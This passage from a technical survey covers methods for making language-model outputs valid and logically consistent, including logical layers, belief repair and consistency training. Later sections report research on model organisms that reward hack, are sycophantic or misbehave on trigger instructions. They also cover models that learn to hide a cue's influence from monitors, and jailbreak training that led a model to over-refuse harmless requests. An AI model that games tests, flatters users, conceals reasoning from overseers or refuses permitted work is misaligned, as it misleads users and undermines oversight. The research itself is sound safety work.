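In the coherence tests described earlier, Li and colleagues recorded how much probability mass Qwen3.8-27B put on the permitted answers. The median was 0.968, but the mass was below 0.8 for 29.8% of the questions that asked whether "either" of two labels applied. The probabilities for an "either" question and its counterpart about the remaining label should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.343 on average. This average fell to 0.278 when they kept only answers with a mass of at least 0.8, so the low-mass answers accounted for some of the measured incoherence.

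For longer outputs, the tester multiplies the feasible masses of all the steps. The average of this product over many masked outputs estimates the total probability that the model placed on valid outputs. In the example of A and B, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. A small sample can mislead. Ten masked outputs have a 35% chance of all starting with A, which would give an estimate of only 0.01.

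A low mass does not necessarily mean that the model is refusing. Reddy and colleagues found that a model may put most of its probability on an opening such as "Ok" when the format requires a bracket. To tell a stylistic habit from a refusal, the tester needs to see which tokens the mask blocked, or let the model finish the same answer without the mask. A high mass does not prove honesty either, because a model can learn to fill in forms readily with invented answers.

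### Valid choices with the wrong meaning

A choice from a fixed list is the simplest constrained grammar, as Tang and Zheng point out, so the typed decision models described earlier have the same limits. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* measured how often such models follow an option's name rather than its definition. One question asked whether a person should inspect a record of an AI agent's work. Normally "yes" meant that someone should and "no" meant that nobody needed to. The researchers then swapped the two definitions and stated the new ones in the input. A model that followed the definitions would have kept the same decision by switching its answer.

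Swapping the definitions of the two answer names changed the decision of Laya, an open model, on 76.9% of 1,200 questions when the names were "yes" and "no", but on only 6.5% when they were 0 and 1. For the commercial model Jev, the rates were 32.5% and 2.1%. The swap exposed these errors without an answer key, because the right decision should not depend on which name it carries.

The paper recommends neutral names, but they have drawbacks. On questions with three or more options, replacing Laya's original names with letters cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Later work, summarised in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), found that deleting the definitions did not change the accuracy of four open models. A developer who corrected a mistake in a definition might therefore see no change in those models' decisions.

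## Logical layers and the repair of contradictory beliefs

A grammar can force a model to answer "yes" or "no", but it can't stop the model from answering that a picture shows a cat and then that it doesn't show an animal. To prevent that, a developer has to write a rule that relates the answers, such as "if it is a cat, it is an animal". The developer can build the rule into the network's last layer, give it to a program that repairs finished answers, or use it in training. A correct rule can fix mistakes because it adds knowledge that the model lacked or failed to apply, but it can also make mistaken answers consistent with one another.

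### Layers that rule out combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, apply the idea of masking to whole combinations of labels. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a network gives to combination y for input x. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. The layer outputs

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

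where Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all combinations. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal", and treats the two labels as independent.

| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.48 | 0.706 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.32 | 0 |
| Animal but not cat | 0.12 | 0.176 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.118 |

Here Z is 0.68. The layer lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.71 and raises that of "animal" to 0.88. The new probability for "animal" is more accurate if the picture shows a cat, but less accurate if it shows a teapot.

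Nobody could list every combination of hundreds of labels, so the layer computes Z directly with a circuit, a compact network of sums and products. Coherent hierarchical classifiers, which Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz introduced in 2020, are simpler because they handle only category trees. They raise each category's probability to at least that of its subcategories, so "animal" would go from 0.6 to 0.8.

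Ahmed and colleagues compared the two designs on 12 datasets. Both designs' predictions always fit the hierarchy, but the probabilistic layer got the full set of labels right more often on 11 of the datasets. On images of microscopic algae, it did so 58.7% of the time, against 48.2% for the hierarchical classifier. On one of the datasets about gene function, the figures were 2.3% and 1.4%, so both systems almost always got at least one label wrong even though their predictions were coherent.

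A harder test is to predict the shortest path across a map, weighted by terrain, from a picture of the map. On 12 × 12 maps, Ahmed and colleagues' network predicted a valid path 56.9% of the time and the shortest path 55.0% of the time. A training penalty for invalid paths raised these figures to 61.2% and 59.4%, and the logical layer raised them to 100% and 78.2%.

Exact methods could not handle larger maps until *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduced a layer that assigns values to variables one at a time. For each variable, the layer chooses the value with the highest network probability among those permitted by the rules and earlier choices. A program processes the rules in advance so that no early choice leaves a later variable without a permitted value, although this step can take exponentially long when many variables interact. The table gives the results on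 30 × 30 maps.

| System | Valid path | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer added after training | 100% | 11.5% |
| Layer used in training and kept | 100% | 12.1% |
| Layer used in training, then removed | 9.4% | 5.7% |

The last row shows that the network learned little from training with the layer, which enforced the rules almost entirely by itself. A developer can therefore still see most of the network's mistakes by saving its output before it enters the layer. The network alone missed the cheapest path on 94.9% of the maps, and a simple check for broken paths would have caught nearly all of these failures. With the layer, the system still missed the cheapest path on 88.5%, and the same check would have caught none of them. A traveller would still prefer the system with the layer, because an unbroken route is usable even when it isn't the cheapest.

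### Overturning the cheapest answers

A developer who can't change the model can collect its answers and repair them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a question-answering model's answers as "beliefs", each weighted by the model's confidence, and also gave each logical rule a weight. A solver then labeled each belief true or false to minimize the total weight of the answers it overturned and the rules it broke. Computer scientists call this a weighted maximum satisfiability problem.

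In one of their examples, the model classifies a pine as a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. There are two rules, each with a weight of 1: every tree is a plant, and no plant is a vertebrate.

| Plant | Tree | Vertebrate | Answers overturned | Rules broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True | True | False | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
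| True | False | True | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| True | False | False | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| False | True | True | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| False | True | False | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| False | False | True | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| False | False | False | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Rejecting "vertebrate" carries the lowest penalty and is the correct choice. The answer about trees helps because rejecting "plant" would mean also rejecting "tree" or breaking a rule.

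Now suppose that nobody asked about trees and that the model's confidence in "vertebrate" was 0.95. The penalty is 0.95 for rejecting "vertebrate", 1.0 for leaving the contradiction and 0.9 for rejecting "plant". The solver therefore rejects "plant", and the memory now records a pine as a vertebrate and not a plant. Both answers are now false, and the contradiction that could have alerted an auditor is gone.

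On average, though, repair substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. Kassner and colleagues used 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 rules gathered from existing databases. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Repair raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, rose from roughly three-quarters to about 95%.

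The rules happened to suit the model's main fault, which was marking too many false statements as true. It marked about 98% of the true statements as true, but only about 54% of the statements it marked as true were correct. One of its errors was marking as true the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about which categories exclude each other are good at removing such errors, but they would do less for a model whose false answers were already consistent with the rules.

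Some repairs went wrong. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also said that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the repair changed it.

Kassner and colleagues also added stored answers to later prompts. When the prompt stated that a swallow is not a fish, the model correctly answered that a swallow has no gills. Combining these stored answers with the solver raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6%. But adding them could also spread mistakes. When the prompt stated that a poodle is not a mammal, the model's answer to whether a poodle is a dog changed from yes to no.

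### Rules estimated by another model

Writing thousands of rules by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, ConCoRD, that instead uses a second language model to predict whether one answer implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying the odds of the answers in it. If the second model gives a probability r that two of those answers contradict each other, ConCoRD also multiplies the score by 1 − r.

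Suppose a model gives Afghanistan's capital as Tbilisi with probability 0.6 and Kabul with probability 0.4, and Georgia's capital as Tbilisi with probability 0.8. A second model is 90% sure that Tbilisi can't be both. ConCoRD scores the pair of Tbilisi answers by multiplying the odds of each by the 10% chance that they are compatible, which gives 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Switching Afghanistan's answer to Kabul removes the conflict and scores 0.67 × 4 = 2.7, so ConCoRD makes the switch. A setting tuned on separate examples determines how much weight each model gets.

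On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and consistency from 0.835 to 0.920 for Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters. With the hand-collected rules in place of the estimated relations, consistency was higher, at 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862. A developer choosing by consistency alone would therefore have picked the less accurate version. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations worked better than rigidly following fixed rules.

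On questions about images, repair raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. Accuracy would have reached 82.4% if the repair had always picked the right answer when it was among the model's top two, so enforcing coherence achieved only part of the possible gain.

### The record of repairs

A developer who saves the original answers can also log each replacement, the rules involved and the penalties for the lowest-penalty option and the runner-up. In the bad repair of the pine answers, those penalties were 0.90 and 0.95, so the log would show that the solver had almost no basis for its choice. A person could review such close cases first. For the rat, the log would show which weak rules had combined to overturn a correct answer.

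Patterns across the log could also reveal a bias. If a shopping assistant's answers about its maker's products needed repair three times as often as its answers about rival products, an auditor would know to investigate how it answers questions about its maker's products. Kassner, Mitchell and their colleagues did not test models trained to deceive, so we don't know how well this would detect deception.

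There is some evidence that people can make good use of a visible store of answers. In a brief trial, Kassner and colleagues let a person correct the false beliefs in memory after the first tenth of the questions, making about six corrections on average. The corrections raised the final F1 and consistency by 2 percentage points each, on top of their direct effect.

The log contains only conflicts that the rules cover, so a false answer that breaks no rule leaves no entry. If the system also puts repaired answers into later prompts, the later "original" answers reflect those repairs. An auditor who wants answers unaffected by the repairs has to ask those questions again without the repaired answers in the prompts.

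### Training on logical rules

Repair also has to run every time the model answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that a solver makes answers consistent within one call but not across calls. They instead trained models, called LoCo-LMs, to follow the rules without a solver.

Their training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, the score whose pull towards overconfidence came up earlier. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". If the model gives probability a to "flower" and b to "mortal", the loss is

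L = −log[1 − a(1 − b)].

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the rule holds with probability 0.46. Raising b to 0.9 increases this to 0.91, but lowering a to 0.1 increases it to 0.94. A model could therefore satisfy the rule by denying that daffodils are flowers, so Calanzone and colleagues tied that statement to its known truth value.

They first trained Macaw-Large on facts about seven entities and tested it on the BeliefBank statements.

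| Method | Factual accuracy (F1) | Implications obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Repair with ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Training with the rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the statements were false, so the model learned to call nearly everything false. Rules were most useful when facts were scarce. When both methods could use 75% of the available facts, ordinary training did about as well, scoring 0.97 and 0.98 against 0.95 and 0.98.

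Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on different kinds of rule to see whether training on one kind improved results on the others. The last two columns of the table compare the model's answers with one another.

| Rules used in training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Implications obeyed | Opposite answers to a claim and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
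| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implications alone, the model gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. A tester who checked only facts and implications would have thought it nearly perfect. Training on negation, however, also helped with reversed implications ("if it is not mortal, it is not a flower"), raising consistency from 0.48 to 0.68.

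Transfer to new subjects was also mixed. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on properties of broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower classes. Its average score across accuracy and consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but its score on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. A newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 0.52 to 0.78 on the BeliefBank test after training on both kinds of rule. These are small models. Frontier models already pass simple negation checks, so they may have less to gain.

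### Training on consequences

Deductive closure training needs no list of rules. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a model write a set of claims and then write statements that each claim implies or contradicts. The model estimated the probability that each statement was true. A program chose the most probable set of true-or-false verdicts that contained no contradiction, and the researchers trained the model on those verdicts.

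For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the false claim that country music began in the United Kingdom, 0.2 to the implication that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.9 to the contradictory claim that country music began in the American South. If the program accepts the original claim, it must also accept the implication and reject the contradictory claim, for a score of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If it rejects the original claim, it can reject the implication and accept the contradictory claim, for a score of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second score is higher, so the program marks the original claim as false.

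If the misconception were stronger, with probabilities of 0.8 for the implication and 0.3 for the contradictory claim, accepting it would score higher, 0.336 to 0.224. Training would then strengthen both the false claim and its consequence. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perpetuate false beliefs and that someone could use it to teach a model a consistent set of falsehoods.

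The method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that removes contradictions, accuracy reached only 77.5%. On 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the model called both claims true in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%, and its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.0%.

Training on the initial claims alone, with no implications or contradictions, produced much of that gain, bringing the share down to 20.4% and raising accuracy to 72.2%. Training on contradictions without implications cut the share further, to 12.0%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.0%, so the most coherent version was again not the most accurate.

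The method also helped models apply new facts. After ordinary training on sentences naming a celebrity's parent, Llama-2-7B could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. Closure training raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For descriptions of people, accuracy in the reverse direction rose less, from 3.0% to 15.7% in one test and from 3.7% to 10.7% in the other.

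### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system can also satisfy logical rules while misinterpreting every term in them. Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits and a program computes their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The developer trains the network only on the final answers. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right.

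| True bits | Bits the network reads | True XOR | System's XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

More examples wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case. Researchers call this problem a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a way of reading concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

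Networks do learn such shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes a system trained on the XOR of three bits that satisfied the logical constraint but misread the bits. It still misread them when the researchers also required it to reconstruct the input image from its concepts. The paper proves that, in general, labels on final answers alone cannot identify the correct concepts.

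*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In one example, a network has to learn four digits from addition rules, and it still satisfies every rule if it swaps 1 and 2.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences more clearly with a driving example. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights stops at the right times, but for the wrong reason. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for people in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for "pedestrians" would be worthless, because the network's concept of a pedestrian is wrong.

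Nobody has a reliable figure for how common shortcuts are in real use. Marconato and colleagues give no overall rate, but they cite nine studies that found shortcuts in systems trained under standard conditions, and they conclude that shortcuts occur naturally in benchmarks. They also note that shortcuts do no harm if users need only accurate, valid answers to the original task.

Checking the final answers can't reveal a shortcut, so testers need other evidence. The most direct evidence is a label on the concept itself. If someone labels one of the images as a 0, testers can see that the reversed network misreads it. Such labels cost money, though, and often don't exist.

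A second task that uses the same concepts can also help. If the system must compute AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the reversed network fails on two of the four pairs, because it outputs 1 for two 0s and 0 for two 1s. The second task must be one where reversing both bits changes the answer for at least one pair. Testing whether the two bits are equal would not help, because reversing both never changes the answer.

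Without concept labels or a second task, developers can train several networks and compare their concepts. BEARS, a method from 2024, encourages the networks in an ensemble to interpret the concepts differently while still fitting the task labels. If one network reads two bits correctly and another flips both, their average probability for each bit is 50%, though both give the same XOR with full confidence. Users can see from the disagreement that they shouldn't rely on the bits, but they can't see which network is right. Ordinary ensembles can miss the problem because networks trained in the same way may all learn the same shortcut.

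## Training models to behave the same across related prompts

Someone has to write or estimate each logical rule that relates different claims. Invariance means only that an irrelevant cue leaves the answer unchanged, so a developer can make training data by adding such cues to questions the model already answers. The developer does not need an answer key, because the model's behaviour on the original questions serves as the target. For the same reason, consistency training can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

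### Copying answers and matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues proposed in 2024, begins with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2. The developer records the model's answer, then adds a cue in which the user says they prefer a wrong option. Training teaches the model to give the recorded answer to the cued prompt, word for word. If x is the cued prompt and y is the recorded answer, the loss is

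L_BCT = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after reading x. If the cue has lowered this probability to 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Training that restores it to 0.9 brings the loss down to 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth, so if the model got the clean question wrong, training teaches it to stick to its mistake.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal activations. Let h(x) be the activations at a given layer and token when the model reads prompt x, and let h₀(x) be the same activations in a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

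L_ACT = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

For example, if two activations are 1 and 2 on the clean prompt and 1.5 and 1 on the cued one, the squared distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every token made the model's behaviour diverge. ACT uses only prompts, not answers.

To test whether matching activations could help, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read cued prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying only a single layer's activations raised the figure to 65%. ACT tries to make the model produce the clean activations by itself.

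### Models that already behaved well

Irpan and colleagues trained five models with each method and tested them on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
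| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The open models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini, which had less room to improve, gained 3 points from BCT and less than 1 from ACT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 2.5 points. Using the model's own answers was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

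They also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, using examples in which a model refused a plainly worded harmful request but complied with a disguised version. Since such training can make a model refuse too much, they also tested the models on harmless requests that look harmful. Each figure below is an average across two test sets.

| Model | Training | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
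|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| | ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| | BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| | ACT | 47.5% | 97.1% |
| | BCT | 14.7% | 91.2% |

BCT gave much stronger protection. On ClearHarm, one of the two sets of harmful requests, it cut Gemini's compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose those requests because they resemble harmful ones, so the figure overstates how often Gemini would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. They expect that mixing harmless examples into the training data would reduce these refusals.

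The two methods change a model in different ways. As Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its answers to clean and cued prompts became more alike, but its activations on those prompts moved further apart. A model that gives matching answers may therefore still be processing the cue.

All these results depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only prompts on which the model's original behaviour was safe. Their method needs no answer key, but someone still has to judge the model's behaviour on the clean prompt.

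### When the lesson carries over to other situations

Developers would like training against one cue to protect a model against others. Gautam, Shah and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). They also tried two new internal training targets, one matching where the model directs its attention in the prompt and the other matching the states inside the layers that process each token separately.

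One of their tests concerned Gemma models' tendency to produce increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Another language model rated this apparent frustration from 0 to 10. In the table, sycophancy is relative to the untrained model.

| Trained to resist | Sycophancy | Complied with harmful requests | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
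| Sycophancy (internal token states) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, which the training data did not include, but compliance with harmful requests stayed about the same. Training against frustration nearly doubled compliance with such requests. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who presses for dangerous help. A developer who tested only for frustration would have considered this run a success.

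The training target also mattered. BCT nearly eliminated frustrated replies, while all three methods that match internal states made them worse. In a summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues recommend matching internal states when the problem comes from text added to an otherwise ordinary prompt, and copying answers when it develops over a response or conversation.

They also applied BCT to models that misbehaved mainly when a particular instruction from their training reappeared in the prompt. They trained the models to respond to prompts containing the instruction with the good answers they had given without it. Misbehaviour fell to near zero in three base models, and it also fell when the instruction was paraphrased. This is encouraging for known triggers, but a developer needs some idea of what the trigger is to add it to a prompt.

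### Models that start out misaligned

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked what happens when the model's own behaviour is a bad target. They built 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. Each organism had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, such as writing a program that recognises its test cases instead of solving the problem.
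- Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, here risky financial advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- A spurious correlation, which led the model to rate restaurant reviews more highly if they mentioned ambiance.
- Sycophancy, in the form of confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. The other five have the organism write new answers, then pick, filter, revise or score those answers and train the organism on the result. As a control, Africa and Mani trained organisms on their single most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

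| Source of the training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Best of three generation methods, chosen by a ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Answer revised by the model | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
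| Answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control: most likely answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The spurious correlation weakened in half the runs, the rate expected by chance. Individual runs varied widely. The ranking model, for example, lowered reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation was 28.6, so some organisms got worse.

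The large effects of BCT and ACT may come partly from damage to the models. Models trained with these methods averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, compared with about 52% for the other five methods. Reward hacking may have fallen partly because a model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat. The damage could also have contributed to sycophancy, because a model that can't find a greatest common divisor has little basis for correcting the user. Irpan and colleagues saw no such damage with the same two methods, so it probably resulted from how Africa and Mani applied them.

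### What selection explains

Africa and Mani prove when methods that choose among candidate answers favour aligned or misaligned ones. Suppose a method samples k answers to a prompt, scores each one, for example by the model's confidence, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s rises, neither this selection nor a larger k can make misalignment less common. If η never rises as s rises, neither can make it more common.

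Suppose half the answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are misaligned. A random answer is then misaligned 40% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers is a high scorer 75% of the time, so it is misaligned 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the time. With the best of four, the rate is 57.5%. If high and low scorers were each misaligned 40% of the time, the rate would stay at 40% however many answers the method sampled.

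The organisms mostly resembled this last case. When Africa and Mani sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score, the rate of misalignment usually differed by less than 10 points between groups. Dropping selection also did little harm. With one version of self-scoring, reward hacking fell by 22% when the method drew a single answer and by 7.3% when it chose among sixteen.

Selection by score therefore can't be the main reason that reward hacking fell. Africa and Mani attribute most of the effect to the new answers themselves, which differ in style and content from the organism's usual output. The control supports this, since three of the five selection methods reduced reward hacking less than training on a single unselected answer did.

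Sycophancy is harder to explain. The control left it almost unchanged, while four of the five other methods raised it, and Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy. But their curves for sycophancy were also nearly flat, and their theorem implies that selection has nothing to amplify when the curve is flat. The comparison with the control is also fairly weak, because most of the methods sampled answers at random, whereas the control always took the most likely one. In matched runs, only one method differed significantly from the control. Africa and Mani leave the full causal explanation open.

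Their broader explanation is that consistency training removes brittle habits and strengthens stable ones. As evidence, they compared the training answers that two Llama models of different sizes wrote for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where both models kept to a template of validation and praise. This evidence is indirect because the comparison tested stability across models rather than across rewordings of a prompt.

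The pattern also did not hold at every model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently. The reversal is tentative because there were so few runs, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to frontier ones.

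### Why the two studies disagree about sycophancy

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' models but increased it in Africa and Mani's. Africa and Mani attribute this to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary assistant usually gives a straight answer when the user states no opinion, so training it to copy that answer on related prompts spreads good behaviour. Their model organisms were already systematically sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This can't fully explain the difference, because the clean prompt in their printed example asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion for the model to agree with. The loss of general ability may account for some of the difference.

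The effect on sycophancy also depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Averaged over the five methods that generate new answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only to continue text. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained to act as an assistant. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. The sharpest rise in sycophancy was therefore in a model at an earlier stage of development than those people normally use. Africa and Mani still advise developers to remove sycophancy before consistency training and to repeat safety tests afterwards. In their experiments, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

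They did not test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed. If their account of stable habits is right, consistency training would be more likely to entrench scheming than remove it.

### A cue that works but goes unmentioned

Those experiments counted how often a fault occurred, but consistency training can also affect how easy the fault is to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can sometimes catch a swayed answer because the reasoning mentions the user's preference. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response that was written without the cue and so never mentions it. The model may learn to ignore the cue, or it may learn only to stop mentioning the cue while still being swayed by it.

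Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained both models on one type of cue, in which the user passes on someone else's argument for a wrong option. They then gave the models much harder questions with six types of cue, five of which were new. For each question, they compared one answer with the cue to one without it. If the cue appeared to have switched the answer to the suggested option, they checked whether the response mentioned the cue.

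After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these swayed answers. This held for the cue they had trained on and for the average of the five new ones. Imran and colleagues also ran a control in which both copies of each training prompt had no cue. The rate of mentions stayed close to the original level, so the drop after BCT came from the consistency objective and not from extra training alone. As in the earlier example of exposed and hidden misalignment, a monitor who counted only the swayed answers that mention the cue would overestimate how much BCT had helped.

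### Matching rates instead of whole responses

Imran and colleagues propose to make only the outcome consistent. Their method, rate matching, samples many responses to the cued prompt and to a reference prompt, usually the clean one, and counts how often each set ends in the suggested answer. Call these rates p and p_ref. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p),

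where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't.

In their example, the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that resists it earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the first kind rarer and the second more common. If the cued rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the user's suggestion when it happens to be right. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a response that points out that the user seems to favour option B earns the same reward as one that doesn't.

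Both methods made the models less easily swayed by the cue used in training, and BCT had the larger effect. On the five new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching produced a significant average improvement with GPT-OSS. BCT made GPT-OSS more easily swayed by one of the new cues, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

Rate matching also kept most of the evidence that cues had swayed answers. Neither model mentioned any of the new cues significantly less often in swayed answers, and GPT-OSS mentioned them more often on average. However, GPT-OSS mentioned the cue used in training significantly less often after rate matching. Rewarding outcomes removes the direct pressure against mentioning a cue, but training a model not to follow the cue can still discourage mentioning it if the responses that mention it are mostly the ones that follow it.

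Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000. However, it required 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in all, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT. The extra computation could be worthwhile because developers could use rate matching where no clean version of a prompt exists, with the average or lowest rate across several versions as the reference.

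Some of the "swayed" answers may have switched by chance rather than because of the cue. Imran and colleagues also counted even oblique references as mentions, and a monitor who didn't know what to look for would miss some of them. They tested two fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear whether rate matching would preserve warnings in a frontier model doing longer and more varied work.

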